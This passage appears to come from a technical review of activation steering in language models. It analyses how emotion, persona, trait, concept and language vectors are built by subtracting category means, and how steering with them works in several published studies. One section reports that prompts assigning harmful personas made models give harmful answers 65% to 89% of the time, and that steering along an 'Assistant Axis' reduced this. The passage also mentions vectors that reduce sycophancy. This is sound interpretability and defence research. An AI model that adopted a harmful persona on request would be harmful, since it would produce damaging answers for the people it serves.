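Separating the two requires a common starting point, because the fear mean and the sibling mean both contain the large background that all activations share. The average over matched neutral texts, *N*, can serve as one. If *m* is the target's class mean and *S* the sibling mean, then

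*m* − *S* = (*m* − *N*) + (*N* − *S*)

The first bracket pushes from neutral towards the target, and the second pushes from the siblings back towards neutral. As before, let *s* be the component that all emotions share and *d* the part specific to the target, with the specific parts averaging zero over the *K* members. The two halves are then

*m* − *N* = *s* + *d*

*N* − *S* = −*s* + *d* / (*K* − 1)

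Pushing away from the other emotions mostly removes emotion in general. In the earlier example with entries for emotion, valence and arousal, joy was at (1, 1, 1) and neutral text at zero. The push towards joy is therefore (1, 1, 1), and the push away from the average of calm, anger and sadness is (−1, 1/3, 1/3). Their sum is the usual joy vector, (0, 4/3, 4/3). Steering with the first push alone should make a text emotional, pleasant and lively, while the second alone should make it less emotional but slightly more pleasant and lively.

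To test this, a researcher would steer the same prompts with each half and with their sum, using the same multiplier for all three. Scaling the halves to equal length would make the comparison invalid, because they would no longer add up to the full vector. None of the steering experiments below compares the two halves. Most use the full vector, so their results apply only to the sum. The speech study at the end uses vectors made from the first half alone.

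The vector also points away from the average of the siblings, but not necessarily from each one. Steering lowers the scores on the siblings' vectors by an average of 1/(*K* − 1) times the rise in the target's score, or a fifth of that rise for six emotions. In the joy example, the sadness score falls, while the anger and calm scores don't change. A close sibling's score can even rise, as in the first four-emotion example, where adding the fear vector raises the anger score because both emotions are unpleasant.

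### Changing how a model reads a face

Xing and colleagues steered each of their vision-language models on new photographs of faces that the model had classified correctly without steering. They added an emotion vector at every image position, scaled to half the average length of the activations at that layer. They asked "How does this person feel?", started the answer with "They feel", and recorded the log-probability of each emotion word as the next token.

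The results for Qwen3-VL on 283 AffectNet photographs, averaged over the six emotions, were:

| What the researchers did | Change for the steered emotion | Average change for the other five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the image vector | +4.96 | −1.43 | +6.39 |
| Subtracted the image vector | −4.69 | +1.21 | −5.90 |
| Added the story vector | +4.77 | −1.09 | +5.86 |
| Subtracted the story vector | −4.00 | +1.04 | −5.04 |
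| Added a random direction | +0.19 | +0.24 | −0.05 |
| Added a direction at right angles to the emotion vector | +0.18 | +0.23 | −0.05 |

An increase of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140. The gaps for the two control directions were near zero, so this isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. The story vectors, which come from text that Qwen3-VL wrote, worked almost as well as the image vectors, even though the cosine between the two was only 0.25.

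It is tempting to read the −1.43 as the push away from the siblings, but some of it could be automatic. A model turns its raw scores for words, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. If *z* is a word's logit, its log-probability is

log *p* = *z* − log *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of e^*z* over the whole vocabulary. Raising the logit for "angry" increases *Z*, which lowers the probability of every other word. Suppose "angry" starts at 0.5% and steering raises its logit by 6.39 without changing any other logit. Its log-probability then rises by 5.0 and every other word's falls by 1.4, almost exactly the reported averages. Only the gap of 6.39 is free of this effect, because log *Z* cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another.

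Subtracting the vectors gives a better test, because lowering a word's probability frees only the probability that word had. On an angry face, subtracting the anger vector can free a lot of probability, but subtracting the fear vector frees almost none. If the model gave the correct word 90% on every face and steering lowered only the steered word's logit, by 5.90 each time, the other emotions would rise by about 0.4 on average. Even if the model were completely certain about every face, they would rise by only about 1. The reported rise is 1.21, which suggests that subtracting the vector also raises the siblings' logits. Recording the logits would settle this, preferably relative to those of unrelated words such as "wooden", since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

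How much the vector suppresses sibling emotions also depends on the model and on where the researchers add the vector. When they added it to the question instead of the image, the steered emotion rose by 2.27 on AffectNet and the others also rose slightly, by 0.13. In Gemma-3-12B, with a fifth of the steering strength, the steered emotion rose by 3.66 while the others fell by only 0.02. A one-versus-rest vector can therefore raise its target without making the other emotions less likely.

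### What else the vectors changed

A large change in log-probability doesn't always change the answer. On RAF-DB, the other collection of real faces, steering changed Qwen3-VL's preferred emotion on 47% of photographs on average, ranging from 13% for disgust to 79% for anger. It changed the model's answer about the person's gender on only 2%. In a separate test on 3,500 AffectNet photographs, the disgust vector made "disgusted" the model's answer on just 32, while the other five vectors succeeded on 14% to 60% of the images tested.

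Xing and colleagues also asked the model whether the scene was safe or dangerous. Adding the anger or fear vector moved the answer towards "dangerous" on both collections, and adding the happiness vector moved it towards "safe". They measured the difference between the two words' log-probabilities, which avoids the problem with probabilities. The result shows that the vectors do more than promote emotion words.

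The effect also appears when the question is about somebody who isn't in the photograph. On AffectNet, the steered emotion rose by 1.63 in that case, compared with 2.37 for the person shown. About two-thirds of the effect therefore remains when the face is irrelevant, so some of it may come from a general tendency to name that emotion.

The researchers also split each vector into a shared part and a remainder. The shared part lies in a five-dimensional space built from the emotion vectors of three models and seven sources of stories and images. For Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors, the shared part raised the steered emotion by 5.14 and the remainder by only 0.68, although the remainder makes up roughly 40% of the vectors' squared length. This helps explain how story and image vectors with a low cosine can have similar effects, because much of their difference lies in directions that hardly affect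 the answer. It also makes confounds less of a concern, since quirks of a single photo collection should mostly end up in the remainder.

The vectors can also steer another model if they are rotated first. Adding Ministral-3's image vectors directly to Qwen3-VL raised the steered emotion by only 0.04. After they were rotated, using the rotation fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs, they raised it by 3.33, about two-thirds of the effect of Qwen3-VL's own vectors.

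### The words a vector promotes directly

Multiplying a vector by the model's output weights shows how much the vector would add to each word's logit if later layers didn't change it. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "sad" vector most strongly promotes words and word fragments such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and most strongly suppresses others such as "excited". The "happy" vector suppresses "angry", and the "desperate" vector suppresses "pleased" and "enjoyed".

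These changes are in logits, so they aren't a side effect of probabilities having to add up to one. The vectors do push away from some opposing emotions, but either half of the subtraction could be responsible. The happy vector could suppress "angry" because happy stories contain less anger than neutral text, or because the average that Anthropic subtracts contains a lot of it. Applying the same multiplication separately to *m* − *N* and *N* − *S* would show how much each half contributes, without generating any text.

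### Preferences and pleasantness

Anthropic also tested whether emotion vectors affect choices. The researchers wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people of their savings. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to compute an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and the fraud 583.

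They then asked how Claude would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors' scores on the words describing the activity. Activities that scored higher on "blissful" tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those that scored higher on "hostile" tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74).

To test steering, the researchers split the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector to the words describing the activities in only one group. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. These changes are about 11% and 16% of the distance between the fraud and being trusted. Across the 35 emotion vectors they tried, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's scores had predicted preferences before steering.

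This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices. But Elo scores, like probabilities, are relative. In the standard system, one player gains the points another loses, so raising the scores of the steered activities would lower those of the others, even though steering left the others' activations unchanged. The vector also acted on the description of an activity, so it may have made that activity seem more pleasant without changing anything like a general mood.

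The correlation of 0.85 doesn't require 35 distinct emotional effects. A high correlation would also arise if these choices depended only on how far each vector points along a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant. "Blissful" would then have a large positive component along that axis, "hostile" a large negative one, and the other 33 vectors would fall in between. Vectors with larger components, positive or negative, would both predict preferences better and influence them more strongly.

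Pleasantness could explain the whole correlation if it correlated at about 0.92 with each of the two measures, since 0.92 × 0.92 is roughly 0.85. The choice of emotions may also have raised the correlation, because the researchers picked the 35 vectors to include both positive and negative predictors, and a wide spread makes a linear relationship easier to see.

We don't know how much of the steering effect comes from the shared valence axis. One test would be to split each vector into its component along that axis and the remainder, then steer with each separately. If only valence matters, the remainder should have no effect, and equally unpleasant emotions, such as fear and disgust, should lower preferences by the same amount. The first principal component of Claude's emotion vectors, which correlates with valence, accounts for only about 27% of their variance. The other components could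 therefore contribute to the effect, but a component with a small share of the variance can still cause most of it.

The baseline matters less here because the same category mean is subtracted from all 35 vectors. If effects add up linearly, this shifts all the Elo changes by the same amount and leaves their correlation with anything else unchanged. This is only approximate if the vectors have different lengths, because steering at a common strength rescales them by different amounts.

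### From classifiers to human readers

A few years earlier, Konen and colleagues had used the same subtraction to compute style vectors and steer Alpaca-7B with them. They tested the model on 50 factual questions and 49 that left room for opinion or description, and judged the answers with automatic classifiers. Steering changed the emotional tone of the open answers but had almost no effect on the factual ones. Steering too strongly could make the text break down, as when a description of a fictional character, steered towards sadness, became "sadly sadly sadly".

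Their positive vector, which came from restaurant reviews, also had an unintended effect. When they used it on a question about family life in 1980, the answer was mostly about delicious meals. Subtracting negative restaurant reviews should have removed the restaurant topic. Perhaps the positive reviews were more often about the food and the negative ones about slow service or the bill, in which case food would be a confound that the subtraction doesn't remove.

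In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the steered output. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. They used a version of Llama 3 8B and vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments. For each of 19 prompts, they generated texts at eight steering strengths per emotion, from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 participants read the 48 texts for one prompt and rated each text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility.

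| Steered emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed the intended emotion in every case except surprise. For most emotions, the texts became harder to understand beyond a steering strength of about 0.15 to 0.2. Comprehensibility fell especially steeply for surprise, so the surprise vector clearly affected the model but didn't make its text express surprise.

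Steering towards one emotion also raised readers' ratings of several closely related ones. Readers rated texts steered towards anger as more disgusted and sadder as well as angrier. Steering towards disgust raised anger, and steering towards fear raised sadness. An automatic classifier mostly showed the other emotions staying flat or falling, which Diallo and colleagues take as a sign that it is more selective than people are. But the classifier's scores are probabilities that add up to one, so when one rises, the total for the others must fall. Readers rate each emotion separately and can give the same text a 5 for both anger and disgust, so their ratings are a better measure of whether steering reduces the other emotions.

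The comparison set may have contributed to this. Diallo and colleagues included neutral comments among the classes they subtracted. Their formula gives every class equal weight, but they write that they did not reweight the unbalanced collection. If they pooled the comments, joyful and neutral ones made up 77% of what they subtracted from anger, while disgust, fear and sadness together made up 11%. The anger vector would then mostly contrast anger with pleasant or unemotional text, so steering with it would make texts more unpleasant in general.

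The abstract makes the effect of steering strength look larger than it was. In a sentence about moderate steering, it gives effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those figures measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion the researchers steered towards. The effect sizes for steering strength are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

The study also used few texts for its large number of participants. There were only 19 for each combination of emotion and strength, one per prompt, and ten people rated each text. The study covers a single model, which the researchers chose partly because it responded well to steering in preliminary tests, and it doesn't include longer conversations. Even so, it is useful evidence that readers notice the changes.

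### When steering towards anger produces happiness

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, tried to control the emotion in a synthetic voice. The model, Moshi, can listen and speak at the same time. Kuli had it speak 720 emotionally neutral sentences while steering it towards one of four emotions, so that only the delivery could change. A speech classifier then scored the recordings:

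| Steered towards | Score for that emotion | Highest score for another emotion | Score for real speech with that emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.328 (happiness) | 0.717 |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.463 (happiness) | 0.458 |
| Happiness | 0.481 | 0.276 (surprise) | 0.633 |
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.037 (happiness) | 0.448 |

Steering produced the intended emotion only for sadness and happiness. The results were similar when Moshi replied in its own words. Steering with random directions hardly changed the emotion, so the shift towards happiness came from the vectors.

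Kuli subtracted the average for neutral speech instead of the average for the sibling emotions, so this result doesn't show that one-versus-rest directions fail to separate anger from happiness. These vectors are only the first half, *m* − *N*, and they keep whatever the emotions share. Anger, happiness and surprise seem to share a lot. The anger vectors from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger from one group and surprise from the other.

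The activations contained the information needed to tell anger, happiness and surprise apart. At two of the steered layers, a trained classifier distinguished the three emotions in new speakers with 66% to 68% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

Kuli then identified the main direction shared by the four vectors and removed some or all of it before steering. Each setting used 240 sentences:

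| Shared direction kept | Anger score when steering towards anger | Happiness score when steering towards anger | Surprise score when steering towards surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.184 | 0.334 | 0.139 |
| 50% | 0.288 | 0.162 | 0.044 |
| 25% | 0.119 | 0.081 | 0.043 |
| 0% | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.031 |

These results can be used to estimate roughly what subtracting the siblings would have done. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise have cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction, while the cosine for sadness has an absolute value of 0.245. If the four vectors are about equally long, subtracting their average would leave anger with 20% to 30% of its component along the shared direction. That is close to the 25% row, where anger scores higher than happiness but both scores are low. The estimate is crude because subtracting the average would also change the vectors in other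 directions.

For anger, keeping half of the shared direction worked best. Keeping all of it made happiness dominate, and removing it left hardly any anger. This fits the split into *s* and *d*. Moshi starts from a neutral delivery, so it may need some of what emotional voices have in common to sound angry. Text models may need the shared component less, since the vectors of Wang and colleagues succeeded in 91.22% of replies without it.

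Moshi's own audio output, not the vectors, accounts for some of the missing anger. When Moshi reproduced real angry recordings, the anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315. It reproduced surprise much better, yet steering towards surprise failed at every setting, so the shared direction can't fully explain that failure.

Kuli tested one compressed version of one model and used one automatic classifier and no human listeners. Someone with the same recordings could subtract the average of the four emotions instead of the neutral average, steer with the resulting vectors, and check whether speech steered toward anger still sounds happy.

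## Personas, traits and topics: categories without a fixed list of members

Most emotion studies start from an existing list, such as six basic emotions or the 27 labels of GoEmotions. Personas and topics have no such list. A researcher choosing personas to contrast with "pirate" could add a smuggler, a tax adviser or a ghost, and has no rule for when to stop. Character traits do have a well-known short list, the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), but a text can be both open and agreeable, so the comparison texts for one trait may also express it. Chat models add a complication because they already have a default persona, the helpful assistant that their developers trained them to be.

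### The default persona against a list of roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared this default with 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed the roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, including both human roles, such as gamer and editor, and nonhuman ones, such as hive and leviathan. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each of a role's five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), giving 1,200 answers per role. For the default, it answered those questions without a system prompt or with one of four prompts telling it to behave normally.

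GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the usable answers, keeping any role with at least ten such answers. The Assistant Axis is *A* − *R*, where *A* is the average for the default and *R* is the average over the fully played roles.

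This has the form of a one-versus-rest contrast, but the target is the default instead of a member of the list. Contrasting one role with the others gives a different vector. For a role with mean *r*, the two are related by

*r* − *A* = (*r* − *R*) − (*A* − *R*)

The left side is the full difference between the role and the default. The first bracket is the role's contrast with the average role, and the second is the Assistant Axis. With the default as the neutral baseline, the axis is the shared component *s* from the emotion example with its sign reversed. It contains what role-playing in general adds or removes, which the first bracket leaves out.

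So the axis can show that a model has left its default persona but not which persona has replaced it. The angel and demon personas lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers when the next question invited harm. Across 2,750 opening turns, position along the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers that followed. Conversely, contrasting the pirate with the other roles might give a direction that distinguishes a pirate from a ghost, but a researcher would also have to subtract the axis to turn the default Assistant into a pirate.

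Steering experiments confirm that the axis affects how firmly a model keeps its default persona. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant end and told it to be a debugger, it responded as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to prompts that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activations from falling below a set value along the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks.

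The axis seems to encode more than being an AI. Two base models, which have not yet had assistant training, described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in spiritual terms when steered towards the Assistant end.

### How much the role list matters

Replacing the role list changes the axis by the difference between the old and new role averages. One extra role among 275 hardly changes the axis, but a different overall mixture could. The list includes bards, ghosts and prophets, which may partly explain the theatrical prose at the far end of the axis. A list of ordinary occupations might produce less theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

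The sorting of answers also shapes the average. Models asked to be a lawyer or a researcher typically take on the job but still say that they are an AI, so these roles have fewer fully played answers and may drop out. The remaining roles probably make the average less like the Assistant than the original list would. The judge also treats mentioning being an AI as a sign of incomplete role-play, so the axis inevitably reflects, in part, whether an answer mentions it. A role can keep as few as ten of its 1,200 answers, and its questions then no longer match those of the default.

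The first principal component of the role vectors runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis exceeds 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Subtraction doesn't force this agreement, since the analysis left out the default. However, the analysis included partly played roles, in which the answers still identified the speaker as an AI. It used 377 to 463 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 102 vectors in each model came from such answers. The component may partly separate these answers from fully played ones, and the default would naturally fall on the partly played side. Repeating the analysis with only fully played roles would settle this.

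*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) offers a more direct check by contrasting the Assistant with only five roles, drawn at random from the far end of the published axis. The resulting vector has a cosine of 0.831 with that axis, so about 69% of its squared length lies along it, which is a lot for five roles out of hundreds. But choosing roles by their position on the axis makes agreement more likely. Five roles from the near end, or five occupations, would be a harder test.

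The language of the conversation can matter more than the list of category members. Vectors built in languages with plenty of training data had an average cosine of 0.918 with the English vector, compared with 0.713 for languages with little data. The vectors for languages with little data were also only about half as long, so noise may account for some of the difference.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between assistant and role-play answers as a measuring scale, "not as a canonical or unique Assistant-persona direction". One reason for caution is that, in its experiments, some internal features that push the model's output towards storytelling also move its activations towards the role-play end, even when those features are barely active in ordinary assistant answers. Part of the measured difference between the Assistant and a persona such as a pirate may therefore be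 the difference between answering and storytelling.

### A trait against its opposite

Researchers usually compare a trait with its opposite. Lu and colleagues built 240 trait vectors this way, adapting the persona-vector method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts for each trait. A pair for "impolite" has one instruction to answer harshly and one to answer politely and respectfully. The researchers check that the two prompts produce different behaviour, then subtract the average activation for answers that show the opposite from the average for those that show the trait.

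The vector for a trait doesn't depend on which other traits are in the study, so adding "sarcastic" leaves the vector for "impolite" unchanged. The vectors also don't have to sum to zero. The method allows traits to overlap, so an answer can be both impolite and sarcastic.

The weakness of contrasting each trait with its opposite is that many opposites resemble each other. The opposites of impolite, callous and petty all describe a considerate assistant, so all three vectors would include a general shift from considerate to inconsiderate. Subtracting the average vector of related traits would remove that shift and leave what is specific to impoliteness. The 240 trait vectors do have a lot in common, since four principal components account for 70% of their variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven do in Llama. The first component runs roughly from calm and conscientious to edgy and impulsive.

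A trait's opposite may also be the model's default. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines neutral prompts alongside the positive and negative ones, so a researcher can split a trait vector at its neutral point, as with the fear vector. If the model is polite by default, the neutral average lies close to the polite one, and nearly all of the "impolite" vector is a departure from normal behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a consistent pattern from steering two models towards 53 traits. In the smaller model, steering towards impoliteness raised the average score for that trait by 41 points, while steering towards respectfulness changed its score by −1.6. A reply that is already respectful has little room to become more respectful, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model lacks a direction for respect.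 Subtracting the respectfulness vector would be a fairer test.

### Why steering one trait moves the others

Contrasting a trait with its opposite still doesn't guarantee that steering will change that trait alone. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, built Big Five directions from texts labelled high or low on each trait, then steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B in both directions along each one. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to a personality interview from 1 to 5 on all five traits. For Llama, the differences between positive and negative steering were:

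| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The side effects are about as large as the intended ones. In Ministral, steering towards neuroticism raised neuroticism by only 0.7 but lowered extraversion by 1.2.

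Removing the overlap between the vectors hardly reduced the side effects, although the overlap looks like an obvious cause. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), whose layer-selection method the study adopts, reports that agreeableness has a cosine of −0.55 with neuroticism and 0.25 to 0.37 with the other three traits. Bhandari and colleagues therefore adjusted the five directions to be at right angles to each other. The largest side effect, averaged over the five traits, fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. The steered text also became less fluent than in their earlier work.

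Adjusting the openness vector *v* to be perpendicular to the agreeableness vector may not stop it from changing agreeableness. Let *g* be the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases agreeableness in the output. Adding *v* changes agreeableness by roughly *v* · *g*, so *v* would have to be perpendicular to *g* to leave agreeableness unchanged. The agreeableness vector need not point the same way as *g*, because it comes from how the model's activations differ between texts.

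*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives an example of this gap, in which nearly perpendicular vectors change the same behaviour. Its vectors for roles such as Skeptic reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, about as well as a vector made specifically for that purpose. Yet every role vector has a cosine below 0.17, in absolute value, with the sycophancy vector, so less than 3% of the role vector's squared length lies along the sycophancy vector.

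The rating method may exaggerate the interference. Four of the Big Five are socially desirable and neuroticism isn't, so a judge biased towards friendly, confident answers may raise the first four scores and lower the fifth. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis. Human ratings of specific behaviours, such as whether an answer proposes something unconventional, would help distinguish real changes in several traits from a better overall impression.

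Other studies find less dependence. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly perpendicular Big Five directions, but derives them by regression, which can weight the activation's entries differently from a difference of averages. *PERSONA* (2026) steers with a "nervous" vector that has a similarity of 0.60 with "careless", finds that carelessness rises less than nervousness, and concludes that the steering stays on target. In *ORBIT* (2026), the same two attributes can be almost perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so a single table of cosines can't settle whether two traits are independent in a model.

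### When the siblings contain the target

None of these trait vectors subtracts the other traits. Doing so would raise a problem that hardly arises with single-label emotions. Suppose openness and agreeableness each add a pattern of length one to the activation, at right angles to each other, and that 60% of the texts in each class also have the other trait. Writing *o* and *a* for the two patterns, and leaving out the background, the contrast is

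(*o* + 0.6*a*) − (*a* + 0.6*o*) = 0.4*o* − 0.4*a*

The subtraction removes 60% of the openness because 60% of the agreeable texts were also open. With more siblings, the share removed is the average share of their texts that also show the target. If every text in the study were both open and agreeable, the subtraction would leave nothing.

Rescaling the vector restores its length but also magnifies noise and any confound that didn't shrink with the target. It doesn't change the scores' order, which is a problem in itself. The table compares this vector with a contrast between open texts and texts that are not open, where the share of agreeable texts is the same on both sides:

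| New text | Open minus agreeable | Open minus not open |
|---|---|---|
| Open only | 0.4 | 1 |
| Open and agreeable | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeable only | −0.4 | 0 |

The sibling contrast gives the same score to a text that is fully open and fully agreeable as to one that is neither. This would rarely matter if the classes were mutually exclusive, but many people are both open and agreeable. Steering with the vector would make an answer more open but less agreeable. Xenos and colleagues report gains for the Big Five, but their score covers only the target trait, fluency and relevance, so the gains don't rule out this side effect.

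Restricting the data to texts with exactly one trait would remove the overlap, but every text high in openness would then be disagreeable or at least neutral. A better design would cross the traits, as Anthropic crossed emotions with topics, using all 32 combinations of the five traits at two levels each. If each combination has the same number of texts, subtracting the average over the 16 combinations low in openness from the average over the 16 high in it cancels the other traits, as long as their effects simply add up.

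When effects aren't additive, a combination may need its own vector. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts directions for joint targets and measures how much of them the single-function vectors explain.

### AxBench's negative examples

Topics overlap as much as traits do, and they have neither a short standard list nor natural opposites. AxBench uses one general comparison set for every concept, so it doesn't need other members of a category. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) reports that AxBench's full collection has about 16,000 concepts. They come from labels that describe the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into many separate parts. The collection is therefore a list of labelled features that isn't divided into categories.

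*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 72 positive and 72 negative examples for each concept. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples by answering an instruction in a way that includes the concept. The negative examples are ordinary answers by the model under study, and the same 72 are used for every concept.

The positive and negative examples differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive ones and a Gemma model wrote the negative ones. They also respond to different instructions. For a programming concept, all the positive examples answer programming instructions, compared with about 15% of the negative ones. A difference of averages can pick up both the authorship and the instructions. Subtracting the average over other concepts' positive examples would remove the difference in authorship, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. That may be one reason centring helped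 Xenos and colleagues on this benchmark.

Authorship could also make a vector look better at detection than at steering. The ordinary negatives in the detection test again come from the model under study, so a direction that tracks GPT-4o-mini's style would help separate them from the positives, but it would not help make a model write about bridges. Difference-of-means vectors are among the best detectors in Wu and colleagues' results, while their steering scores in the HYPERSTEER comparison are 0.18 and 0.32 out of 2 for the two Gemma models, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for a prompt. The gap has other possible causes, including the general difference between detecting a concept and controlling a model's output.

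The detection test also includes harder negatives. GPT-4o-mini, which also writes the positive texts, takes an ambiguous word related to the concept and writes a text that uses it in another sense. For a concept about financial banks, the text might describe a river bank. These negatives test whether the vector responds to the meaning or only to the word. But they aren't about the concept's siblings, the other members of its category. For the Golden Gate Bridge, one of the benchmark's concepts, a sibling would be the Brooklyn Bridge. Without texts about siblings in the comparison set, the vector may represent bridges, San Francisco or landmarks in general.

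A researcher without a fixed list of members can also subtract the average over all her data. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this as a common approach when no matched opposite is available. The average is in effect a pooled category mean, dominated by the most frequent behaviours.

### Languages as an easier case

Languages avoid several of these difficulties. Most texts are in one language, the list of languages is long but finite, and translation can hold the topic constant. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, use FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into 200 languages. They average a model's activations for each language, then subtract the average over all languages, which they call the content vector. This is the one-versus-rest contrast with a crossed design, since every language has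 the same sentences.

The method aims to stop models from answering in the wrong language. If the question and answer should be in the same language, it adds that language's vector. If a French question needs a German answer, it adds the German vector and subtracts the French one. This subtraction cancels the content vector, just as steering from anger to joy cancels the category mean, so the choice of other languages has no effect.

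Sterz and colleagues point out that users can add a language later without recomputing the existing vectors. This is exactly true for switching between languages, but a single vector requires keeping the old content vector. Even so, adding one language would barely change an average over 200. In tests covering 18 languages and three models, the method reduced wrong-language answers and largely preserved task performance.

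*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) also subtracts all other languages from the target and finds that the resulting vectors group by family, such that Romance languages resemble one another, as do Germanic languages. The subtraction makes the languages' vectors less similar on average, so it can't have created these similarities by itself.

In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use such vectors to generate training data. They contrast each of 11 languages with the other ten and steer four models while the models write examples in the target language. They then train a small classifier on those examples and test it on human-written text. Across all languages, all models and three layers, steering raised the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) by an average of 2.6 points when the prompt contained no examples and about 2 points when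 it did. The effect varied widely, and for Amharic it ranged from −3.4 points with a Gemma model to 10.6 with a Llama model.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the language contrast. Cegin and colleagues also tried "quality" vectors, which subtract machine-translated text from human-written text in the same language. These raised the score by almost the same amounts, 2.8 and 1.9 points, even though they point strongly away from the language vectors for most languages. They also chose the best of four steering strengths for each setting, while the unsteered model had no strength to tune. Testing random directions tuned in the same way would show how much of the improvement comes from more varied generated examples.

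Their list also leaves out English, which is probably these models' default language, just as the Assistant is their default persona. The 11 languages share whatever separates all of them from English, so the subtraction removes it. That shared component may be more useful than the contrast with Czech for correcting a model that drifts into English while writing Slovak. Adding English to the list would restore less than a tenth of the component. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) instead subtracts a single source language from the target, which keeps the whole component if the source is English.
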